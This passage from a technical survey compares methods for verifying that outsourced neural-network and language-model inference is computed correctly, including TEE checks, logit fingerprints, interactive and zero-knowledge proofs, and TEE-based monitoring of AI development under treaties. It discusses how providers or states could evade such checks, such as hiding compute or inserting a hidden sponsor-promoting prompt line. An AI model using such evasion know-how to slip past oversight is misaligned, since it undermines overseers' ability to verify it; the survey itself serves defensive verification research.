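
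### DarKnight's mixed inputs

*DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2020) avoids the preparation by having the GPU process the noise too. The TEE combines K inputs and one random noise vector into K + 1 mixtures using secret random coefficients. The GPU runs the linear operator on each mixture. The TEE then solves K + 1 equations with K + 1 unknowns to get the results for the K inputs, and discards the result for the noise.

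To check the GPU, the TEE sends it one extra mixture. The TEE then has one more equation than it needs, so it can compute each result in two ways and compare them.

Suppose the operator multiplies by 3, the only input is x = 4 and the noise is r = 10. The TEE sends three mixtures:

- x + r = 14, for which the GPU returns 42
- x + 2r = 24, for which it returns 72
- 2x + r = 18, for which it returns 54

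The TEE gets 2 × 42 − 72 = 12 from the first two answers and 54 − 42 = 12 from the first and third. If the GPU had returned 43 for the first mixture, the two values would have been 14 and 11, and the TEE would have detected an error.

The TEE stores no answers, so the method also works in training. With three images per batch, the GPU does five computations instead of three. In Hashemi and colleagues' tests on VGG16, this setup was about 13 times as fast as running everything in the TEE and 1.45 times as fast as Slalom with masks and checks.

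DarKnight's guarantee is weaker than Slalom's, however. It uses floating-point numbers, so the TEE has to accept small differences between the two values. More importantly, Hashemi and colleagues promise to detect only a single faulty computation or several uncoordinated faults. Assuming that faults are uncoordinated is reasonable for broken hardware, or for several GPUs with different owners, but it is hard to reconcile with their threat model, in which an attacker controls the whole machine outside the TEE and so can coordinate everything the GPU returns.

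DarKnight's privacy proof also has a gap. It bounds what each mixture reveals on its own and adds the bounds, which gives a total of less than one bit for a one-megapixel image. But the mixtures all share the same noise vector, and messages that share noise can reveal more together than the sum of what they reveal separately, as the coin tosses in the discussion of SOTER's distances show. DarKnight's hiding must therefore depend on the secrecy of the coefficients, which the bound doesn't take into account.

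### Logit fingerprints

Masks and mixtures rely on linearity, so the TEE has to exchange data with the GPU at every layer. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) describes a check that covers a whole language model at once. It is for users who send prompts to an untrusted provider and already use some method to keep those prompts private.

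One such method is *fully homomorphic encryption*, the kind of homomorphic encryption that allows any computation. Another is *secure multi-party computation*, in which several servers each hold a random-looking share of the data, and no server can read the data on its own. Both are slow, but if a user already accepts the slowdown, the check adds very little to it.

At each position in a text, a language model produces one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers, called *logits*, determine the probabilities of the next token. Pal and colleagues use the logits for a few test tokens as a fingerprint of the model, so "fingerprint" here means the expected output and not the test input. The check works as follows:

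1. A trusted party runs the model on many random sequences of three tokens and publishes the sequences with their logits.
2. For each request, the user picks one sequence at random from this list and inserts its three tokens at random positions in the prompt.
3. The user adjusts the attention mask, a table of which tokens the model may take into account at each position. The test tokens can draw only on themselves and earlier test tokens, and the real tokens can't draw on them at all.
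4. The user sends the prompt and the table under the privacy method. The provider runs the model without being able to read either, and returns the logits for all positions.
5. The user recovers the logits and compares those for the test tokens with the published ones.

The isolation in step 3 keeps the published logits valid whatever prompt surrounds the test tokens, and it prevents the test tokens from affecting the model's answer to the real prompt.

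With a list of 50,000 sequences, the size used in the experiments, a provider has a 1 in 50,000 chance of guessing which sequence the user picked. The three test tokens can go in about 177,000 different sets of positions in a prompt of 100 tokens, and adding them means the provider has to process 3% more tokens.

### How far apart the fingerprints are

The user needs a threshold that allows for rounding. Pal and colleagues tested small Llama and Qwen models and measured the distance between two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between their logits. The first row of the table gives the largest distance they found, and the other rows give the smallest.

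| What differs between the two runs | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except rounding | 4.08 | 10.9 |
| One step of fine-tuning on one text | 471 | 1,090 |
| Very slight compression of the weight matrices | 833 | 7,223 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| The three test tokens | 2,909 | 68,326 |
| The model, within the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

Honest runs differed by at most 10.9, and even a single fine-tuning step changed the fingerprint by at least 471. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20. The distances are sums over hundreds of thousands of logits, so for Llama, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 471 is an average change of only about 0.001 per logit.

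This is strong evidence that the fingerprints can distinguish models, including the cheaper substitutes a dishonest provider would most likely use. The threshold is less certain. Pal and colleagues measured rounding differences by running the same sequences on a GPU in batches of different sizes. Other hardware could produce larger differences, and so could the privacy method, since many of these methods approximate a model's non-linear steps. The gap between 10.9 and 471 is wide enough to allow a higher threshold, but a user would first have to measure honest runs under the privacy method being used.

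### Limits and speed

The basic check shows that the provider used the right model on the test tokens, but it is much weaker evidence that the provider also processed every real token. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using it alone with privacy methods that preserve the layout of the data, such as multi-party computation.

Their second version addresses this by adding a secret signal to every real token. The user picks one of 100 possible signals and adds it to the numbers that represent the prompt. A small trained predictor then tries to recover the signal from the model's final internal values at each position. The predictor recovered it about 99% of the time, and the signal didn't make the model's predictions worse.

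A provider that skips tokens has at most a 1 in 100 chance of matching the signal, which is far above 2^−40. Honest providers can also fail. If the predictor independently had a 1% chance of being wrong at each position, an honest run on 128 tokens would pass only about 28% of the time. Pal and colleagues use the same signal for the whole prompt, so the errors may not be independent, but they acknowledge that neither soundness nor completeness is perfect.

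They compared the second version with zkLLM, which they consider the best system for *zero-knowledge proofs* of language model inference. Such a proof convinces a user that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. Both systems ran Llama-2-7B on an A100 GPU with a 128-token prompt.

| | Second version, with multi-party computation | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 1 token | 22 seconds | 370 seconds |
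| Generating 100 tokens | 38 minutes | 10 hours |
| Checking 100 tokens | 18 seconds | 117 seconds |

Pal and colleagues put the speed-up at about 15 times, but they also point out that the guarantees aren't equivalent. A zero-knowledge proof holds however the provider behaves, while their check depends on a predictor that sometimes fails and on servers that don't collude. If all the servers pool their shares, they can read the prompt, and the check no longer works. The user also has to trust whoever compiled the list and trained the predictor.

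The method takes 22 seconds per token, which is still far too slow for ordinary use. Privacy accounts for almost all of that time, so the check makes sense mainly for people who need privacy anyway.

### A hidden list and a hidden question

SOTER keeps its list of known answers secret but exposes every test derived from it to the GPU. Pal and colleagues make their list public and use encryption to hide which entry the user is asking about. A provider could memorise all 50,000 answers and still not know which one to give. The provider also learns nothing from the tests about later choices, so the same list can serve every user for as long as the model stays the same.

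Chung and colleagues had already made this distinction in 2010. In their first schemes, the worker sees the stored tests, so the verifier can use each one only once. To reuse them, the verifier encrypts the whole message again under a new key, and the worker computes on it without seeing the tests.

Even then, their guarantee ends once the worker learns that the verifier has rejected an answer, because the rejection may reveal something about the stored tests. The verifier has to keep its verdicts secret or prepare new tests after each rejection. A public list is less exposed to this problem because the user makes new random choices for every request. The only long-term secrets a rejection could endanger are any encryption keys the user keeps.

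*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) also uses public tests, taken from existing collections such as medical images with known diagnoses. The client mixes these samples with several copies of each real query, shuffles everything and runs the model jointly with the server under secure two-party computation. The client accepts the results if the model labels enough of the public samples correctly and gives the same answer for all copies of each query.

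The copies greatly strengthen the check because the server doesn't know which messages are copies. To get a wrong result accepted, it must make the same error on every copy of a query and avoid errors on any message that would expose it. For R queries with B copies each and T public samples, where T is at least B, the probability of this is at most R divided by the number of ways to choose B messages out of RB + T. With 100 queries, six copies of each and 60 public samples, this bound is just under 2^−40.

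Each query requires 6.6 inferences, and private inference already takes a lot of time and network traffic. In Dong and colleagues' test with ResNet50 over a simulated long-distance connection, inference took 8.7 minutes and 10 GiB of traffic. Their proof also requires the two-party protocol to hide the client's inputs from a server that breaks the protocol's rules, but the protocols they build on were designed for servers that follow the rules.

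Encrypting the inputs would defeat the purpose of SOTER, which is to make a slow TEE faster. Pal and colleagues cite a system that needs about ten minutes to run a 110-million-parameter model once on 128 tokens under fully homomorphic encryption, even with a GPU. A TEE could run a model of that size itself in far less time.

### TrustSeed's altered weights

A verifier can also get a fresh test by changing the model instead of the input. *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, DATE conference, 2026) does this for companies that install language models on many devices, such as chatbots in shops, and want to know whether anyone has tampered with the weights.

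Fixed test inputs are weak here because anyone with a clean copy of the model can work out the right answers in advance. In TrustSeed, the company's server is the verifier, and each round goes as follows:

1. The server sends a random token and a new secret seed to the TEE in the device, over an encrypted connection.
2. The TEE uses the seed to select some of the model's weights and change them temporarily.
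3. The device runs the altered model once on the token. The TEE computes a hash, a short digest, of the last hidden layer's values and the output probabilities, signs it and sends it back.
4. The server makes the same changes to its own clean copy, runs the same token and compares the hashes.
5. The TEE restores the original weights.

Answers from earlier rounds are useless because every seed produces a different model. The server has to run the altered model itself to get each expected answer. That is acceptable for a powerful server that checks a device occasionally, but not for a slow TEE that checks a GPU on every request.

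Alsharkawy and colleagues found that flipping one bit at random changed the hash about 70% of the time, and flipping seven changed it every time. They flipped only the most significant bit of a weight, so smaller changes might be harder to detect. TrustSeed also detected all the deliberate tampering they tried, including hidden backdoors. On a desktop with an RTX 3090 graphics card, TrustSeed was up to 127 times as fast as hashing the entire model, and on two small devices it was 7 to 30 times as fast.

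Their evidence that the answers are unpredictable is weaker. They changed more and more weights and counted how many output bits flipped. With 700 changed weights, about 30% flipped in the worst case, compared with 50% for unrelated outputs. Like the distances between SOTER's fingerprints, this measure can't rule out patterns in the output as a whole. The stronger reason to expect unpredictable answers is that the seed is new and secret. The protocol also relies on a time limit for the reply.

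Any rounding difference between processors changes the hash, so an honest device could fail the check. A correct hash covers only the state of the weights during that round. TrustSeed doesn't check the answers the device gives users between rounds.

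## What each kind of check assumes, and whether evasion can be ruled out

When people say that someone evaded a check, they may mean one of three things.

The check may be *unsound*, meaning that wrong results can pass more often than its designers allow even if all their assumptions about the hardware hold. For example, even if SOTER's TEE works perfectly and keeps the stored fingerprints secret, its check gives no useful bound against an adaptive adversary, because every test comes from a fixed basis.

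An *assumption* may turn out to be false. For example, if Slalom's secret vector leaks from the TEE, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that machine.

A provider might also cheat in a way that falls outside the check's *coverage*. Suppose it adds a hidden line to every prompt, telling the model to recommend a sponsor's products. The GPU still multiplies all the matrices correctly, so a check on matrix products finds no error.

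Each problem calls for a different repair. An unsound check needs a new design, since better hardware can't make it sound. If the secret leaks, the verifier can keep the design and draw a new secret. A gap in coverage usually calls for a second check alongside the first.

### Interactive proofs

Some checks don't need a TEE. In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) applied *interactive proofs* to neural networks, which they say had not been done before. The client sends a batch of inputs, the server returns the outputs, and the client asks a series of random questions about the computation. It accepts the outputs only if all the answers are consistent.

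The main tool is the *sum-check protocol*, which lets a client check the sum of a huge number of terms without adding them up. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind. For a small example, take

g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy.

The server claims that the four values of g where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 13. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

1. The server adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 3 + 7x. The client checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 10, add up to 13.
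2. The client picks a random x, say 4. The formula gives 31, so the server now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 31.
3. The server sends g(4, y) as a formula in y, which is 9 + 13y. The client checks that 9 and 22 add up to 31.
4. The client picks a random y, say 6. The formula gives 87, and the client computes g(4, 6) itself, which is also 87.

The protocol saves no work here, but with 30 variables the sum has about a billion terms, and the client needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of g.

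If the claimed total is wrong, the server's first formula must also be wrong, or it would fail the check in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the wrong formula matches the right one at the client's random x with probability at most 1/101. If they don't match there, the server must support another false claim in the next round, and its chance of success is again at most 1/101. The probability that the client accepts a wrong total, called the soundness error, is therefore at most 2/101.

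Ghodsi and colleagues used a far larger prime, p = 2^61 − 1. For a batch of b inputs and a network with N neurons, including the input layer, their bound is 3bN/p. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, that is about 1 in 77 billion.

SafetyNets works backwards through the network, turning a claim about the output into a claim about the layer before, and so on until it reaches the inputs, which the client knows. The client has to process all the weights once per batch, so the method saves work only for large batches. In tests on networks with three and four layers, checking was 8 to 80 times faster for the client than running the network. The server did less than 5% extra work, and the proof took less than 8 kB of traffic.

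SafetyNets handles only addition and multiplication, which excludes ReLU. The networks in its tests squared each value instead, and the client computed the final softmax itself. Ordinary language models don't fit these limits, so SafetyNets is now mostly of historical interest, though newer systems still use sum-check.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of language model inference

A SafetyNets client must know the weights and exchange messages with the server during the proof. Zero-knowledge proof systems remove both requirements:

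1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short digest that prevents it from changing them later.
2. It runs the model on integers and records every intermediate value.
3. It writes the computation as equations between these values. For functions such as softmax, it shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table, which is called a *lookup*.
4. It commits to the recorded values and computes the random questions by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't choose the questions itself.
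5. It sends the answers as one file, which the client can check without the weights.

Strictly speaking, most of these are *arguments* rather than proofs. An interactive proof is sound even against a server with unlimited computing power, while an argument assumes that the server can't break the cryptography, for example by finding two inputs with the same hash.

The table gives reported speeds. The figures for zkLLM, zkGPT and Attestable, a vendor's system, come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The figures for Sable and FlashProve, both from November 2026, come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

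| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | about 1.5 | server CPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | H100 GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 111 | H100 GPU |

Sable follows the same steps as the others, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. The systems also differ in what they prove and at what security level, so the table is more reliable for the trend than for ranking them. FlashProve's model also activates only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though some of that gain comes from a newer GPU. A few published figures are projections. For example, *NanoZK* (2026) gives about two minutes for GPT-2 on GPUs,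 based on CPU tests of much smaller layers.

Proving is slow partly because it can make little use of the low-precision arithmetic that GPUs do fastest, and partly because it has to account for every intermediate value. For one text of 16,384 tokens, Sable's record has about 600 billion numbers and 700 billion lookups. That is far too many to fit in the GPU's memory, so the prover works through the model layer by layer and recomputes values it can't store.

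Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve's overhead per GPU is about 72 times ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, but Solberg compared them with his own integer version of the model, not ordinary serving software. At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens.

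Checking is much faster. A client takes about 21 seconds on one processor thread to check a FlashProve proof of a 1,024-token request, and 19 to 56 seconds to check a Sable proof.

### What the proofs cover

FlashProve comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) motivates it by noting that a routing service might substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might tamper with the tokens on their way to the user. A proof shows that each response came from the committed model.

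Solberg points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof covers only the model's most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but holds them to a looser standard than being the model's top choice. FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling that most chatbots use, and it accepts a truncated reply as valid. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the sampling and the rule for stopping.

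Sable's proofs don't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends the system only for open models. The proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 MiB compared with about 19 MB for FlashProve.

Both systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model, which differs slightly from the original. The most likely token differs from the 16-bit model's at 7 to 9% of positions for FlashProve's version, and at about 14% for Sable's version of Qwen2.5. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because many of these positions have two nearly equally likely tokens. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof covers a user's reply only if the provider also uses the integer version to generate it.

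In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving responses from unmodified serving software. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters currently takes about 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that it hides the private data is incomplete.

A commitment shows that the weights haven't changed, but not that they are the advertised ones. Anyone can check this for an open model by downloading the weights and recomputing Sable's digest, but users of a closed model would need someone they trust to examine the committed weights. Even without this examination, a proof would let an outside evaluator confirm that the provider still serves the model the evaluator tested. Pogorelec mentions that confirming this is currently a problem.

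### Compact records of activations

*TOPLOC*, from 2025, trades exactness for speed. The provider runs its usual floating-point software and hashes features of the model's *activations*, its internal values, into a short record. A verifier reruns the text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the activations match the record closely enough. The random projections in Karvonen and colleagues' *DiFR* work similarly.

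Xia and colleagues describe activation fingerprints as a low-overhead check with statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the check adds little work for the provider and lets it keep its usual software. But the verifier needs hardware that can run the whole model. It can process the finished text in one pass, like a prompt, which is faster than generating it token by token. If checking every reply still takes too much computation, the verifier can recheck a secret random sample.

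Experiments can show that the tolerance separates honest runs from known kinds of cheating, such as using a smaller model, but as with SOTER's random changes, they can't give a bound for every possible deviation. Such evidence may well be enough for a customer who mainly suspects a provider of saving money on the model.

Some designs have several providers run the same computation and resolve disagreements by re-execution. According to Xia and colleagues, this requires only one provider to be honest, but a user can't verify the outcome alone.

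### GPUs with their own TEE

The GPU can also be part of the trusted hardware, an option NVIDIA has offered since its H100. In confidential mode, the CPU's TEE and the GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, and recent systems also encrypt traffic among GPUs. Each chip signs a report on the software or firmware it runs, and the GPU releases its session keys only after these reports pass verification.

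If the whole model runs on attested hardware, including softmax and sampling, the verifier has no untrusted results to check. Attestation gives users evidence of which software ran, but they have to trust that the software and chips work as intended. A GPU with a faulty arithmetic unit could pass attestation and still return wrong products, which a Freivalds check would probably catch.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the performance of a server containing eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs with confidential computing on and off.

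| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Inference with untuned software, or long prompts and short answers | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The arithmetic runs about as fast as before, and the delay comes from communication. Each command the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with the protection as without it. When the software recorded the commands once and sent them as a package, each step took 1.04 times as long.

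Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but other measurements are roughly in line with theirs. Chrapek and colleagues found losses of 4 to 8% on an H100, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the loss on an H200 is high for small batches and short inputs and shrinks as they grow. All these figures measure speed, and Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume the security guarantee.

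If such GPUs are available, speed is no longer a good reason to split a language model between a CPU TEE and an untrusted GPU. Chen and colleagues object that the required hardware and firmware aren't yet common, especially outside large data centres, while VeriAttn works with any GPU.

### The assumptions side by side

| Check | What must stay secret | What the user must trust | What the check covers | Cost |
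|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tests from a stored set (SOTER) | the stored pairs, and which inputs are tests | the TEE, and that nobody can tell tests from real inputs | linear operators, on the tested inputs | about a tenth of the running time |
| Encrypted tests (logit fingerprints) | the user's random choices and any keys | the privacy method and whoever compiled the list | the model's work on the test tokens | 3% more tokens, on top of very slow private inference |
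| Freivalds checks (Slalom, VeriAttn) | the random vectors | the TEE and its copy of the weights | all outsourced matrix products; in VeriAttn also exponentials, within a tolerance | little arithmetic for the check, but the TEE does the rest of the work |
| Interactive proof (SafetyNets) | each random question until the client asks it | the client's own computer and copy of the weights | the whole network, if it uses only addition and multiplication | under 5% more work for the server |
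| Cryptographic proof (FlashProve, which is zero-knowledge, and Sable, which isn't) | nothing on the client's side | the cryptography and the checking program | an integer version of the model, for the tokens in the statement | roughly 40 to 95 times ordinary computation |
| Activation records (TOPLOC) | which replies the verifier will recheck, if not all | the verifier's copy of the model and the tolerance | the whole computation, approximately | little for the provider, one pass through the model for the verifier |
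| GPU with its own TEE | the keys inside the chips | the chipmakers, the firmware and the attested software | everything that runs inside the protected area | about 1 to 8% for well-configured inference |

No check in the table both takes little computation and avoids demanding assumptions when used on a current language model. SafetyNets comes closest, but it only works for networks that almost nobody uses.

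### Proofs against trusted hardware

Ghodsi and colleagues argue for proofs because a proof doesn't require the client to trust the server at all. A client using trusted hardware has to assume that the manufacturer is honest and the chip is tamper-proof, and has no good way of checking either. A soundness proof also covers cheating strategies that nobody has thought of yet, which testing can't do.

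Hardware-security researchers answer that published work has already compromised TEEs, the part that many of these checks require users to trust.

This is a serious objection to Slalom but not to SafetyNets or FlashProve. Slalom's theorem is as rigorous as the one behind SafetyNets, but its verifier runs in a TEE on someone else's machine and has to keep its secret vectors there. The SafetyNets client and the FlashProve verifier run on the user's own computer, so a flaw in the server's hardware can't make them accept a wrong result.

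After a vendor fixes a flaw, verifiers can reject reports from chips with the old firmware. This protects future results but leaves doubt about the ones that users accepted while the flaw existed. A user who has kept a zero-knowledge proof, however, can check it again years later if the underlying cryptography is still secure.

Proofs depend on software too, though. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their protocol is sound. They also wrote a verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by the theorem. It is slow, so users would normally run a faster C++ verifier, which gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and someone still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they mean what people think.

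Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A bug in it could make honest proofs fail or reveal something about the weights, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

Most users will probably choose based on cost, since almost any service can accept a few percent extra, but not proofs that cost 72 times as much as inference. A provider could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of replies. Proving one in a thousand would add about 7% to the total. As with other spot checks, the provider would have to commit to its replies before the sample is drawn, and a single substituted reply would almost certainly go undetected.

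### TEEs for monitoring AI development

The same trade-offs arise in proposals to monitor AI development under an international agreement. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) discusses whether TEEs could be used for this monitoring. The essay comes from a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the author's views are not necessarily the institute's.

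Under such an agreement, companies might declare what their data centres compute. Inspectors would want to know whether the declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, and whether anything is missing.

TEEs are well suited to the first two questions. Attested software could log every run, apply safety filters and enforce access controls, and inspectors could confirm that it does so without reading anyone's conversations, which would reduce the conflict between privacy and oversight. Companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to offer private AI services, so Gloria Z argues that inspectors could build on products that customers already want.

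Completeness is much harder to establish, because an attestation describes only one virtual machine, not everything else the hardware does. Gloria Z roughly calculates the effect for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If 1% of that capacity went unaccounted for, it would add up to 10^24 operations in a little under four months, which is the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Gloria Z suggests combining attestation with measurements of power use and network traffic, random challenges and recomputation of selected workloads, but acknowledges that nobody has a settled design for this.

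The assumptions are also less plausible in treaty verification than in ordinary cloud computing, where the worry is a provider that cuts corners. A government that wanted to break a treaty might have physical access to the chips and influence over the company that made them. All attestation ultimately depends on keys that a few chipmakers control, which Gloria Z considers the hardest part to accept.

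Gloria Z considers today's TEEs unacceptably vulnerable for this purpose, but is optimistic that vendors can fix the flaws and that open chip designs would let rival parties inspect the hardware they all rely on. This optimism seems reasonable for flaws in design and firmware, though opening the designs wouldn't by itself settle who controls the keys.

The essay dismisses zero-knowledge proofs because they slow inference by several orders of magnitude. That was a fair summary in June 2026, but FlashProve has since brought the overhead below a factor of 100. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The proofs could make a company's declarations more credible without anyone having to trust a chipmaker. They wouldn't help with completeness, because a proof about one response doesn't show what the other GPUs in the building are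 doing.

### Two sweeping claims

Some checks are sound even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. As long as Slalom's random vectors stay secret, an attacker who controls the GPU and knows exactly how Slalom works can't get a wrong product past its check with probability greater than the soundness error.

When the proof is a single file, as with FlashProve and Sable, a dishonest provider can keep trying proofs in private until one passes, so the bound on its chance of success grows with the number of attempts. Solberg gives a bound of 2^−103 for Sable's underlying interactive protocol. Even after 2^60 attempts, about a billion billion, the chance of success would be around 2^−43, or 1 in 9 trillion.

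The claim is more reasonable as a warning about assumptions, since no theorem can guarantee that a chip won't leak its secrets. But the risk varies a lot between assumptions. Researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs, while the hash functions that Sable and FlashProve use, BLAKE3 and BLAKE2b, have no known practical break, although their security isn't certain either.

The claim is true of the coverage of every check in the table, but it is a weak criticism. If a provider can't get wrong products past a check and overcharges its customers instead, the check has worked as intended, and catching the overcharging requires an audit of the bills.

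A proof settles only the exact statement proved, and only if the theorem's conditions hold. These conditions can fail as models grow. Sable uses a lookup method that is sound only if the number of lookups is smaller than the prime it computes with, about 2.1 billion. A 16,384-token text needs hundreds of times that many lookups. Solberg therefore splits them into groups of at most about 1.1 billion and proves that the combined check is sound. Without the split, the method's soundness theorem would still be valid but would not apply to a text this long.

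A proof of correct computation is also not evidence that the model's answer is right. The digit-recognition network in Ghodsi and colleagues' tests was 99.4% accurate, so for the other 0.6% of digits, an honest server would give the client a wrong answer with a valid proof.
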